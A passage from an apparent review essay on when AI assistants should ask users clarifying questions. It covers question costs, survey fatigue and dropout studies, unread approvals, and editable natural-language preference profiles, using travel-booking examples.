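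The researchers also tested the method on ambiguous shopping requests and on flight choices. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. The next table gives results for the animal and illness tasks combined, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

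| Cost per question | Calculated net value | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The method scored −0.96, worse than asking nothing, when the penalty for each question was high, which is when a busy user most needs it to work. With accurate probabilities, it should on average do at least as well as asking nothing, so the result suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. One possible reason is that the highest of several rough estimates tends to be too high. A developer could compensate by having the agent ask only when a question's estimated value exceeds the penalty by some margin.

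Dong and colleagues supplied the candidate questions and limited users to fixed answers, so they mainly tested how well an assistant decides whether to ask, rather than how well it thinks of a good question. They also treated every question as equal effort for the user, so the tenth counted no more than the first. They acknowledge that real mental effort is unlikely to be so simple.

### Questions that pay off only together

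An assistant that looks only one question ahead may never start a useful conversation. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* illustrates this with an abstract example that is easier to follow as a hotel search.

Suppose Lisbon has six districts arranged in a ring, and the user would love two neighbouring ones, but the assistant doesn't know which. A booking site sells six cheap deals. Each deal covers two neighbouring districts, and the site randomly picks which of the two the room is in after payment. A deal that covers both of the user's favourite districts has a utility of about 0.95. An ordinary hotel by the station has a utility of 0.75 whatever the user prefers. If the assistant asks nothing, it can expect a utility of only 0.35 from any deal, so it books the station hotel.

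The station hotel is still the best choice after a single question. If the assistant asks about one district and the user loves it, two pairs of districts are still possible, and the best deal is worth about 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the hotel. The first question is therefore worth asking only if the assistant can ask more. After two or three questions, it can identify the right pair and raise the utility to 0.95, provided the user answers correctly. Each question reduces utility by 0.02, so the assistant gains 0.20 and loses about 0.05 on average.

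The program in the paper did most of its planning before asking any questions. For some examples this took hours on a 2002 computer, but the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Its approximations were so rough that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

Some newer methods, such as *STaR-GATE*, train language models by rewarding questions that lead to a better answer later. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), another model plays the user and continues the conversation in several ways after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of those conversations. The score adds success at the task to a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

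In a study of 201 online workers who wrote documents with an AI assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with assistants that lacked it. This is some evidence that an assistant can ask more questions and still save people time, at least when they are working on a document with it. An assistant that books travel in the background takes much less of the user's time to begin with, so its questions can save less time.

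The penalty is a rough measure of how much a question burdens the user. It depends on length, so a short question that interrupts a meeting gets a smaller penalty than a long itinerary that the user reads at leisure. It also has an upper limit, and once a conversation reaches it, more questions don't increase the penalty. The reward for engagement might encourage a model to ask questions that the task doesn't need. Wu and colleagues noticed unnecessary questions from a model that they had prompted, but not trained, to be proactive.

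### When to stop

An assistant needs a rule for when to stop asking questions as well as when to start. A fixed number of questions is simple, but it is too many for some users and too few for others. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss from the recommended option falls below a chosen threshold, while Dong and colleagues stop when no single question would help enough to justify asking it.

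Together, these two quantities bound the right stopping point. Perfect knowledge of the user could only remove the expected loss, so no series of questions can gain more than that. Once the expected loss is below the burden of the least burdensome question, the assistant can safely stop. If any single question is worth more than the burden it imposes, the assistant should continue. It needs to plan several questions ahead only when neither condition holds.

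The night train from the earlier example falls into this middle range. Knowing whether the user sleeps well on trains and has the evening free would raise expected utility from 0.6 to 0.7, so booking the flight without asking has an expected loss of 0.1. The assistant can ask about sleep first and about the evening only if the user says "yes", which has a 50% chance, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. If each question reduces utility by 0.02, asking reduces it by 0.03 on average, so the assistant should ask. If each question reduces utility by 0.08, the average reduction is 0.12, so the assistant should book the flight without asking, even though the expected loss of 0.1 is greater than the reduction from a single question.

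A threshold on the expected loss can also keep an assistant asking when no question will help. If the user has never slept on a train, more questions about sleeping on trains won't reduce the loss. Dong and colleagues add that users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to go ahead without an answer.

### Asking during a negotiation

In a negotiation, the value of a question also depends on what the other side will accept. In 2017, Tim Baarslag and Michael Kaisers proposed a decision model for an agent that negotiates for a user and can question the user during the negotiation, where each question is a burden. A question that is useless at the beginning may become valuable after the other side's next offer.

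For example, an assistant might try to get either a lower rate or free cancellation from a hotel in Lisbon. Suppose knowing which the user prefers is worth 0.28 if the hotel is willing to offer a choice, and nothing if it isn't. If there is a 30% chance the hotel is willing, the question is worth only 0.084. If the burden of asking is 0.1, the assistant should talk to the hotel first and ask the user only if the hotel shows some flexibility. However, the hotel might withdraw the offer before the user replies, so if the user is often slow to answer, it may be better to ask at the start.

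*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* includes a related case in which an agent bids in four auctions at once and can make a low, medium or high bid in each. The user may want two of the goods only as a pair, just as a traveller may want a ticket to a concert in Lisbon only with a flight there. The agent can ask about such combinations, with a penalty of 0.01 per question. The paper assumes that the chance of winning at each price is known, so it doesn't model rivals who react to the agent's bids.

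### Preferences that pay off over several trips

All these calculations count the whole burden of a question against one decision. But an assistant that remembers the answer can use it again, and *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should spread that burden over future tasks.

In one example, asking about seats carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking therefore produces a net loss of 0.10 if the answer is used once, but a net gain of 0.05 if it is used for four bookings. An assistant that considers only the current booking will never ask, however often the user flies, because the penalty is larger than the gain from one booking. In general, asking is worthwhile if the expected number of uses is greater than the penalty divided by the gain per use, which is three in this example.

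This assumes that the preference lasts. Suppose the user's preference has a one-in-five chance of changing before each later booking, and the old answer gives no benefit once it changes. The expected total gain over four bookings is then only 0.148, slightly less than the loss from asking the question.

Wang and colleagues built a method that estimates these future gains:

1. A language model picks unknown preferences that might matter and estimates how often the user will need each kind of task, such as booking flights or restaurants.
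2. For each preference, the program solves sample tasks with and without the answer to see how much the answer would help.
3. It multiplies the gain by the expected number of uses and subtracts the cost of asking.
4. It asks the questions with the best return until no remaining one is worth asking or it reaches a limit for that conversation. It keeps the others for later, and drops any that the user has refused to answer.

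The test used synthetic users with 27 attributes each, about half of them hidden at the start. The results are averages for 180 users over ten tasks.

| What the assistant asked about | Questions | Utility before costs | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| What a language model thought most important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
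| What was worth asking for the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| What was worth asking for future tasks | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |

Asking about everything produced the best bookings, but once each question was penalised, it was worse overall than asking nothing. Letting the language model judge which attributes were important enough to ask about was also worse than asking nothing. It asked about every irrelevant attribute in the benchmark, such as a user's favourite colour. These results depend on the assumed penalty for each question. If the penalty were less than about a third as large, asking about everything would have been better than asking nothing.

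Over 20 tasks, no single task justified asking about 34.4% of the preferences worth learning. The method based on the current task learned 5.1% of these, and the method based on future tasks learned 80.3%. An ideal policy with access to the hidden answers and every future task learned only 44.9%, so the method based on future tasks probably asks too many questions. Its overall advantage in the table, 0.091, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over 20 tasks, the advantage was 0.263 and significant among the 120 users who had at least one preference that no single task justified asking about.

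Although future uses add to the value of asking about a preference, the assistant can usually wait until the first task that uses it. Under the ideal policy, the assistant never asked about these preferences before then. For example, a travel assistant can usually wait to ask about seats until the user books a flight. If one task needs more answers than the assistant can reasonably request at once, it can ask for some of them sooner.

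The method also didn't need good forecasts. It performed essentially the same (6.760 against 6.755) when Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's predictions with the assumption that every kind of task was equally likely. They suggest that the tasks in their benchmark may be spread unusually evenly across kinds, or that the small model they used may be a poor forecaster. A forecast might help more for someone who flies weekly and never orders office supplies.

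### The cost of disclosure

An answer can cost the user something even if it takes no effort to give. Wang and colleagues add this to the price of a question:

total cost = λ × asking cost + β × disclosure risk

Here λ and β set how much each part matters, and the disclosure risk depends on how sensitive the information is. If the user refuses to answer, the burden of being asked remains, but there is no disclosure risk.

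A sensitive question is less worth asking if the user might refuse to answer. Suppose an answer would add a benefit of 0.3 over later trips, while the effort and the disclosure each subtract 0.1 after weighting. If the user is certain to answer, the net benefit is 0.1. If there is a 50% chance of refusal, the expected benefit falls to 0.15 and the expected loss from disclosure falls to 0.05, but the effort still subtracts 0.1, so the expected net benefit is zero.

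When the method chose questions without accounting for disclosure risk, users' risk rose by more than half, from 0.058 to 0.092, while the utility of the bookings changed by only 0.007. In this benchmark, an assistant could therefore avoid the more sensitive questions with almost no effect on its bookings. But the simulated users refused all the most sensitive questions, so the test provides little evidence about cases where that information would help.

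Careful wording can also reduce the risk. A travel assistant can ask whether the user needs an aisle seat without asking about the medical condition that makes it necessary.

A fixed risk for each kind of information also ignores who receives it. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that a system could elicit preferences to increase its own profit, in which case users might want to hide them. If a user would pay up to €300 for a €200 flight, it is useful for their own assistant to know this, but telling an assistant run by an airline might cost them €100. Wang and colleagues describe their risk term as part of a model, not a guarantee of privacy, and recommend that users give consent and be able to see, edit and delete what the assistant has stored.

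### What evidence would settle the dispute

Most of these researchers would accept the basic rule, but they choose the penalty for asking a question themselves. The penalty is 0.02 in one experiment and 0.15 in a separate example, and neither number comes from observing people answer questions. Changing the penalty can reverse the conclusion, as it does for the assistant that asks everything.

Companies could check whether an agent's questions are useful by having it record, before asking each one, what it would do without an answer. If the agent would have booked flight A, asks about price and time, and then books flight A anyway, the answer made no difference to that trip. If this happens often, it would suggest that the agent asks too much, although some of the answers might help later. When an answer does change the booking, the company still has to find out whether the new booking was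 better, for instance from cancellations and complaints.

A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence. When an agent estimates that a question is only just worth asking, it could ask in a randomly chosen half of cases, and in the rest book a changeable fare and report it. Researchers could compare the total time users spend, the changes they make and how well the trips suit them. If users did better when the agent asked, the agent was overestimating the burden of its questions or underestimating their value. The experiment should record how many reports users read, because acting first relies on users reading them. It should also treat non-refundable bookings separately.

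Testing whether a question's future value justifies asking it would take longer. Researchers would need to follow people over perhaps twenty real bookings and let some agents ask questions that no single booking justifies. They could repeat some of the questions months later to see how many of the stored answers were still correct.

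## How quickly people tire of questions, and what reduces the burden

Any rule for when to ask a question needs an estimate of how much the question burdens the user, but researchers disagree about what causes that burden. Some think people can answer only so many questions before they become careless or leave. Others blame questions that are hard or don't seem to help. If the number of questions is the problem, a travel assistant should ask fewer. If difficulty is the problem, ten easy questions may be better than three hard ones. And if people mainly want to see a benefit, the assistant should show them better flights after each answer.

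### Telling fatigue from disengagement

Elicitation fatigue makes answers worse, while disengagement means that the user quits, ignores queries or approves everything without reading it. One traveller may answer nine questions carefully and close the app at the tenth. Another may get through thirty by always tapping the first option. The second case is worse because the assistant will treat those taps as real preferences.

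Researchers look for several signs of either problem, but each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Answers get faster | The user has learned the format |
| Repeated questions | Answers disagree more often late in the session | The user has formed a clearer preference |
| Uniformity | The user gives everything the same rating | The options really are about equally good |
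| Dropout | The user leaves before the end | The user already has what they came for |
| Approval time | The user approves faster than anyone could read | The user knew what the request would say |

Answers to repeated questions are especially easy to misread. For *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint experiments with 3,289 people. In these experiments, people choose between two options that differ on several attributes, as a traveller chooses between two flights. Each person made five choices and then faced the first one again, with the two options swapped on the screen. Everyone had passed an attention check, but depending on the study, only 73% to 81% picked the same option both times, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

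Two answers to the same question disagree when exactly one of them is a mistake. If each answer has the same independent chance e of being a mistake, then

agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

and 75% agreement implies that about 15% of answers are mistakes. Five choices are hardly enough to tire anyone. Everyone also did a second set of six choices, with much the same results. A developer who finds 25% disagreement at the end of an interview therefore can't blame fatigue without knowing how much there was at the start.

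### Long surveys and long runs of choices

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from surveys. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Of those told 10 minutes, 75% started, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. The survey presented its blocks of questions in random order, so that later questions wouldn't be systematically harder or duller than earlier ones. People answered later questions faster, and their answers were shorter and more uniform.

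Asking about 50% more questions had little effect on participation in an Austrian survey. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, randomly assigned 4,000 households to receive either the full European Social Survey, with 274 questions, or a version with 182. The invitation letters gave the expected length as 50 or 35 minutes. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one. Among people who responded online, about one in eight gave up partway through, whichever version they received.

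The quality of the answers was also similar. Of the 121 questions compared, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one, a difference that could easily be chance. Near the end of both versions, people rated how much they resembled 21 described characters, and the ratings varied about as much in the long version as in the short one. However, each household had received €5 in advance, and the person who completed the survey got a voucher for €10 or €25. Both versions were also long, so the experiment can't show whether people answer more carefully when there are only five questions.

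Political scientists ran a similar test on choices in 2015. They had 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, choose between two imaginary presidential candidates 30 times. Every profile included the candidate's education and party, which would have influenced later choices less if people had stopped reading. Education changed a candidate's chance of winning by about 19 percentage points in the first choice, 15 in the second and 14 in the thirtieth. For party, the figures were 26, 24 and 23. Most of the decline came right after the first choice, when nobody could have been tired. A sample of 1,613 people from a survey company showed the same pattern.

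These findings are more compatible than they seem. Galesic and Bosnjak's survey included open questions, which people can answer more and more briefly, while a choice between two candidates takes one click however tired the person is. Length also had a clearer effect on whether people took part than on how well they answered. Hanson and colleagues cite another web survey in which 31% responded to a 91-item version and 19% to a 359-item version. A busy traveller may therefore be more likely to refuse a long interview than to answer it badly.

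### How many questions shoppers and film fans accept

Unlike people taking a survey, people using a shopping system answer questions to find a product. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) built an experimental system that asked questions to find a target product. People answered between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most kept going until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of answers contradicted the product's description.

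Two smaller studies with online workers suggest that the kind of question matters more than the number. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 workers answered an average of 15 questions per product, taking a median of five seconds each. They got 1.5% wrong and were unsure about 3.5%. In *Learning to Ask* (2024), 26 workers answered an average of nine questions, got 12% wrong and were unsure about 11%. In the first study 95% of participants found the questions easy, compared with 71% in the second. The systems and products differed, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that people make mistakes mainly because they have answered too many questions.

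The workers in *Learning to Ask* also said afterwards that they would be willing to answer about six questions, three fewer than they had answered. The CoShop benchmark has a similar limit of five turns, though a single turn can contain several questions.

Few experiments have measured dropout among people who came to a service for their own reasons. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) did so with 351 new users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. New users saw pages of ten films and had to rate at least ten before getting recommendations. The study compared four ways of choosing which films to show.

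| Films shown | Average pages to finish | Users who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 1.9 | 10 of 91 (11%) |
| Similar to films already rated | 2.3 | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| Popular and informative | 4.0 | 13 of 92 (14%) |
| Mostly random | 7.0 | 16 of 76 (21%) |

Dropout rose with the number of pages, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Users in the last row had declined to join the experiment, so they may have been less patient from the start. The averages also leave out everyone who gave up. Among the groups that the researchers assigned, the gap between 11% and 14% comes from three people.

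The same study found that the most informative questions can be useless in practice because few people can answer them. A person's rating of a film that divides opinion reveals more about their taste than their rating of one that everybody likes. But when Rashid and colleagues showed people the films with the most divided ratings in a pilot test, two participants had to look through several hundred titles before they found ten they had seen. A travel assistant would make the same mistake if it asked whether the user liked a particular guesthouse in Lisbon. If 2% of travellers have stayed there and each opinion yields one bit of information, the question yields 0.02 bits on average. If 60% can answer a question about a large hotel chain and each answer yields half a bit, that question yields 0.3 bits on average.

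### Why paid participants may last longer

Most of this evidence comes from people who were paid to answer. The workers who compared 30 pairs of candidates received $1.25, or about four cents per pair, and hardly any quit early. Many had done a lot of surveys before. They had also set aside the time, whereas someone who asks an assistant to book a flight usually wants to spend that time on something else.

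Studies that pay participants can underestimate how many people would quit a real service. An unpaid user who loses interest closes the app, but a paid participant may keep clicking to collect the fee and give some careless answers, which can look like fatigue. Attention checks don't solve this, because participants may read just closely enough to pass them.

The task differs too. In the shopping studies, participants answered questions about a product the researchers had already chosen, so most questions had a correct answer. A real traveller asked "Would you accept a stop to save €60?" has to work out what they want. This probably takes longer than the five-second median in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* and may tire people sooner.

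Real users have something to gain from answering questions because, unlike paid survey workers, they will live with the recommendation or the flight. A traveller planning a honeymoon might happily answer more questions than a survey worker would, but might resent even one when booking a taxi.

### Approvals that nobody reads

When an assistant asks permission before each purchase, a high approval rate may mean that its choices are good or that the user has stopped reading. Suppose 5% of the purchases it proposes contain an error. A careful user who catches 90% of the errors approves 95.5% of the purchases, while a careless user who catches 10% approves 99.5%. These rates are similar, and a developer might even take the higher one as a sign of a better assistant.

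Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the permissions list when installing an Android app. An agent's requests may get more attention when they involve a specific payment, or less when they arrive every few minutes.

Some users openly stop approving each action, such as the experienced programmers who often let Claude Code run without approval. In one respect this is safer than approving everything unread, because the agent's developer knows that nobody is checking and can add other safeguards.

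A company could measure how often users approve requests without reading them by comparing how long each request stays on the screen with how long it takes to read. A better test is to occasionally put an obvious error in a request, such as the wrong date for a flight to Lisbon, and see whether the user objects. The company should get users' consent beforehand and block the faulty booking even if the user approves it. Users who know about the test may read more carefully than they otherwise would.

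### Making each question easier

Erdem Biyik and colleagues argued in 2019 that a robot should consider how easily a person can answer a question, as well as how unsure the robot is about the answer. Information gain accounts for both, and choosing comparisons by it produced easier questions and faster learning in simulations and a user study. For a traveller who dislikes stops but isn't sure how much they would pay to avoid one, "direct for €300, or one stop for €180?" may be hard, while "direct for €190, or one stop for €180?" is easy. The easy question is useful only if the assistant doesn't already know that the traveller dislikes stops.

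Easy questions can also be redundant. MovieLens users found it easiest to rate films similar to ones they had already rated, since a fan who has seen one *Star Trek* film has probably seen the rest. But when Rashid and colleagues used existing ratings to test the method of asking about similar films, 57 ratings collected this way predicted users' other ratings about as well as eight ratings of randomly chosen films.

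Comparisons are often quicker than other formats. In *Choice Vectors*, Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first tried to learn people's preferences through a long survey, then through a chat with a language model, which about 20% of users left after a few exchanges. Their third version showed pairs of statements and asked which one the user agreed with more. Twenty people answered about ten of these each, usually within three minutes. They report that dropout fell by more than half, but in a group of twenty, a fall from 20% to 10% is a difference of two people. The third version also let users see each choice change the system's output immediately, so the comparison format may not be the only reason fewer people left.

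Ratings and direct questions also have advantages. When Clayton and colleagues questioned people twice, about a week apart, they gave the same answer to direct questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time, but made the same choice between candidates only 80% of the time. People find it easier to say that they prefer direct flights than to weigh a direct flight against a saving. An assistant booking a flight still needs to know how the user would make that trade-off, so it may have to accept the less reliable answers.

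MovieLens later replaced individual ratings with choices between groups of films, each described by three examples and three tags. GroupLens' *Onboarding new users in recommender systems* reports that rating 15 films had taken over five minutes, and choosing groups took less than half as long. Users judged their first recommendations to be better, but the system predicted their ratings slightly less accurately because choosing groups doesn't show how generously someone rates. *Who doesn’t like dinosaurs?* (Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, 2020) also reports a sign-up process that made recommendations more accurate while keeping effort low. A travel assistant could similarly offer a choice between "cheap and flexible" and "direct and well rested", and set several weights from one answer.

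The assistant could also offer a guess for the user to edit, such as "I'll look for an aisle seat, no stops and nothing before 8:00." People generally find it easier to react than to compose, and GATE's participants often rated judging examples as less demanding than writing a description. Suppose a blank question takes 15 seconds to answer, while a guess takes 4 seconds to read and another 15 to correct if it is wrong. If 80% of guesses are right, the user spends 7 seconds on average, and guessing saves time as long as more than about 27% are right. But if users overlook half of the wrong guesses, 10% of the stored preferences will be wrong. The assistant should therefore treat an unedited guess as weaker evidence than an answer the user typed.

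### Batching, spacing and showing results

An assistant with three questions can ask them together or one at a time. Suppose each interruption reduces utility by 0.03 and each question by another 0.01. Asking all three together reduces it by 0.06, while asking them separately reduces it by 0.12. However, the first answer may make the others unnecessary. If the user says that the company's travel office will book the hotel, the assistant doesn't need to ask about neighbourhoods and breakfast. With these figures, asking all three together is better unless the first answer settles the other two more than 75% of the time.

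Evidence from surveys discourages spreading questions over several days. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment that divided a 30-minute survey into two 15-minute parts. The single long version got a higher response rate than the two parts combined. They also cite a classic list of what makes surveys burdensome, which includes length, effort, stress and how often researchers contact people. Spacing out the questions shortens each session but increases the number of contacts.

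An assistant can spread out its questions more easily than a survey can, because its users come back when they need something. It can ask about seats while the user is booking a flight and leave hotels for the next trip, without sending a separate request. Asking during a related task also makes the reason for the question obvious.

Showing what an answer changed might help people see why the question was worth answering. After the user says they would pay €60 to avoid a stop, the assistant could move the direct flight to the top of the list and mention why. Zou and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. Most of their participants kept answering until they found the product, and irrelevant questions made some of them stop. Neither finding isolates the effect of visible progress, though, because a system that makes visible progress is usually also asking better questions. Reordering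 the list after every answer to keep people interested could also mislead users into thinking that a trivial preference mattered.

### Learning how a user wants to be consulted

People may differ in how they want an assistant to consult them. Some would approve every purchase individually, while others would rather approve a whole trip at once or nothing at all. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can notice such differences. It covers 14 aspects of an agent's behaviour, each with two or three possible settings, for a total of 31 settings. The aspects include whether the agent asks for missing details all at once or gradually, how much it explains, and what it does when a tool fails.

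In each test, GPT-4.1 plays a user with one of these settings and must show the preference through its behaviour without stating it. For example, a user who wants no confirmations becomes impatient when the agent stops to ask for one. The agent has separate tools for telling the user something while it keeps working and for pausing until the user replies. The program records every use of these tools, so it can compare the agent's actions with the user's preference.

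Four language models each did 283 tasks twice, first with no information about the user and then after reading an earlier conversation that contained clues about the user. The same four models rated the interactions from 1 to 5. With the earlier conversation, the average rating for matching the user's preferred style rose 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88, and ratings of the user's experience rose 7.6%. Gemini 3 Flash improved by 32% at matching users' styles, but Kimi K2 improved by only 4%. Reading the history didn't seem to make the models worse at their tasks, since all four also used software tools more accurately on average.

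Part of the gain may not come from learning about the user. Agents with a history were told that unnecessary messages and confirmations would count against them, while the other agents were warned only about missing ones. An agent could score better with many users just by heeding the warning about unnecessary ones. Five volunteers rated 20 of the interactions and broadly agreed with the models' ratings, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.78, but they were rating conversations they had not taken part in.

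Li and colleagues also assigned each simulated user its setting, so although *PrefIx* can show that some agents pick up hints about how to consult a user, it can't show how common each setting is among real people, such as how many travellers want to confirm every booking. Nor does it test whether users who ask for confirmations keep reading them. Someone who asks to confirm everything on the first day might need something different after fifty approvals.

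### Turning dropout into an asking cost

A company could estimate the asking cost from its own dropout rate instead of assuming a figure. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose it randomly gives some new users two questions and others five, and 6% of the first group leave before booking compared with 12% of the second. The three extra questions drove away another 6% of users, or about 2% per question. If a completed booking has an average utility of 0.7 and a user who leaves ends up with 0.3, each departure loses 0.4. The cost per question is then

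0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008

and a question that improves the booking by 0.02 is worth asking.

That assumes the user comes back for the next trip. If the user leaves for good and would otherwise have booked 20 trips, each departure loses 8 and the expected loss per question rises to 0.16. An improvement of 0.02 on one trip no longer justifies the question, but the same improvement on all 20 trips, a total of 0.4, still does. The assistant must count the benefit and the loss over the same period.

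The result is only a rough guide. It leaves out the irritation of people who stay, which biases it downward. It may also be biased upward, because the people who leave first may be those with the least to gain from the assistant. An average over three questions also doesn't show which one made people leave. If most left when the assistant asked for their passport number, removing the question about seats would not have kept them.

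MovieLens shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Users who saw popular and informative films needed 2.1 more pages than users who saw the most popular ones, and their dropout rate was 3.1 points higher, or about 1.5 points per extra page. But with about 90 people in each group, their true dropout rate could be anywhere from 6 points lower to 13 points higher than the other group's. A company would need about 3,800 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dropout from 10% to 12%.

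### A study that could settle the dispute

A large travel service could test all three explanations at once with people booking and paying for their own trips. It would randomly vary how many questions each person gets, how difficult they are, and whether the list of flights updates after each answer or only at the end. The easy and difficult questions would have to be about equally informative, or the easy ones might seem better only because they led to better flights.

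If the number of questions is the limit, ten easy questions with visible results should still drive away many more people than three. If difficulty matters most, people should keep answering easy questions however many there are. If people need to see a benefit, most of those who quit should do so when the list doesn't change. These factors could also combine, so that people tolerate, for example, three difficult questions or twelve easy ones.

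To measure fatigue separately from dropout, the service could ask each user the same comparison twice, early in the conversation for some users and late for others, always with the same number of questions in between. If users changed their answers more often late in the conversation, that would suggest fatigue, although the researchers would have to allow for careless users having already left. The researchers could also pay a randomly chosen group to finish, which would show how far results from paid participants apply to everyone else.

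The study should follow people for several months. A one-day study would count someone who answers twelve questions and books a flight as a success, even if the interview was so long that they never used the assistant again.

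## Whether readable preference models are accurate, corrected and obeyed

Reading a short list of stored preferences takes less effort than answering a series of questions, so a readable model could spare users much of the work of elicitation. A travel assistant might show "will pay up to €60 to avoid a stop" and let the user change the figure. But critics doubt the three conditions this benefit depends on: the list must predict what the user would choose, the user must fix its mistakes, and the assistant must follow it when booking.

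### Accuracy of written profiles

In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed replacing a recommender's numerical description of each user with a text short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. Jerome Ramos and colleagues built such a system in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024). One language model summarises a person's past reviews, and another uses the summary and an item's title to predict how that person would rate the item.

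*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeated the experiment. On Amazon's film and television reviews, predictions based on the written summary were off by an average of 0.687 stars. Matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user with numbers nobody can interpret, was off by 0.686, so using the written summary seemed to reduce accuracy by almost nothing.

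However, this test covered only items that people had already chosen to review. For each of 200 users, Mamie and van den Bergh then mixed one item the user had liked with 99 the user had never rated, and had several systems rank them. An unreadable method trained to rank items put the liked one above 81% of the others on average. Ranking by popularity, which ignores the user, put it above 70%. The system with written profiles put it above 54% when given only titles, and 51%, no better than chance, when also given descriptions. It had mostly learned how generous each person's ratings were. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to the training goal, since matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings did no better. Their result shows that a system can predict ratings well while learning little about someone's taste, but it doesn't count against written profiles as such.

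People can also judge a profile directly. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the editable list of interests that Meta infers for Instagram and Facebook users. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 entries, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. General user models built from emails and screen activity scored 76% to 79% in similar reviews, but an interest such as "painting" is easier to infer than what someone needs to do next. Of the rejected entries, 41% were based on content the user had viewed without being interested in it, and another 29% were passing interests.

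An accurate list can still leave out most of what matters. When Guo and colleagues kept only interests supported by at least three actions in the user's history, the share of correct entries rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the list's coverage of the interests in a reference profile fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. Profiles based on reviews can also leave out dislikes. The average rating in the data that Ramos and colleagues used was 4 out of 5, so most of their profiles contained only likes. A travel profile written from hotel reviews might omit everything the user avoids, such as noise and dawn departures.

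In assistants built on language models, a written record of the user can work better than the user's raw history. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores conclusions about the user instead of retrieving old remarks that resemble the new request. It answered 53.7% of personalised questions correctly with one language model and 48.4% with another, nearly five points better than the best alternative in each case. *ZifaMem* (2026) found that using structured records instead of the full raw history raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for following preferences about content from 49% to 63%, but other models showed no consistent gain. A readable preference model therefore needn't be less accurate than an opaque one, though how much it helps depends on the system that uses it.

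### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A model can predict someone's choices and still misstate how they decide. Suppose a traveller would pay €80 to avoid changing planes but doesn't care whether a journey has one stop or two. All their past bookings were choices between direct flights and flights with one stop. A weighted sum fits these perfectly with a penalty of €80 per stop, and the traveller would probably approve that penalty. When they later travel to a remote island with no direct flights, the assistant pays €70 extra for a route with one stop instead of two, even though the traveller doesn't care about the difference.

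Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the rule people actually use. They assume that a person first simplifies each feature, for example by treating "one stop" and "two stops" as the same, and then combines the simplified features. In its probabilistic form, their model is

P(a preferred to b) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

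where aᵢ is the value of feature i for option a, hᵢ is the person's simplifying rule for that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. If every rule just multiplies the feature by a weight, this is the ordinary weighted sum with noisy answers. Cousins and colleagues instead let each rule be any curve that never changes direction, and fit the curves to the person's comparisons. For the traveller above, the curve for stops would drop sharply at the first stop and then stay flat. Developers can also let one feature change the rules for the others, so that stops matter less on a ski trip.

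This form follows from a few assumptions about choices. One is that the order of the two options makes no difference. Another is that the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over c determine the probability of choosing a over c. These assumptions are weaker than the usual ones because they don't require each feature to have a constant weight.

The researchers fitted separate models to each of 55 people who had decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. They also created simulated people whose rules they knew. The table gives the average share of new choices each model predicted correctly.

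| Model | Study of 15 people | Study of 40 people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

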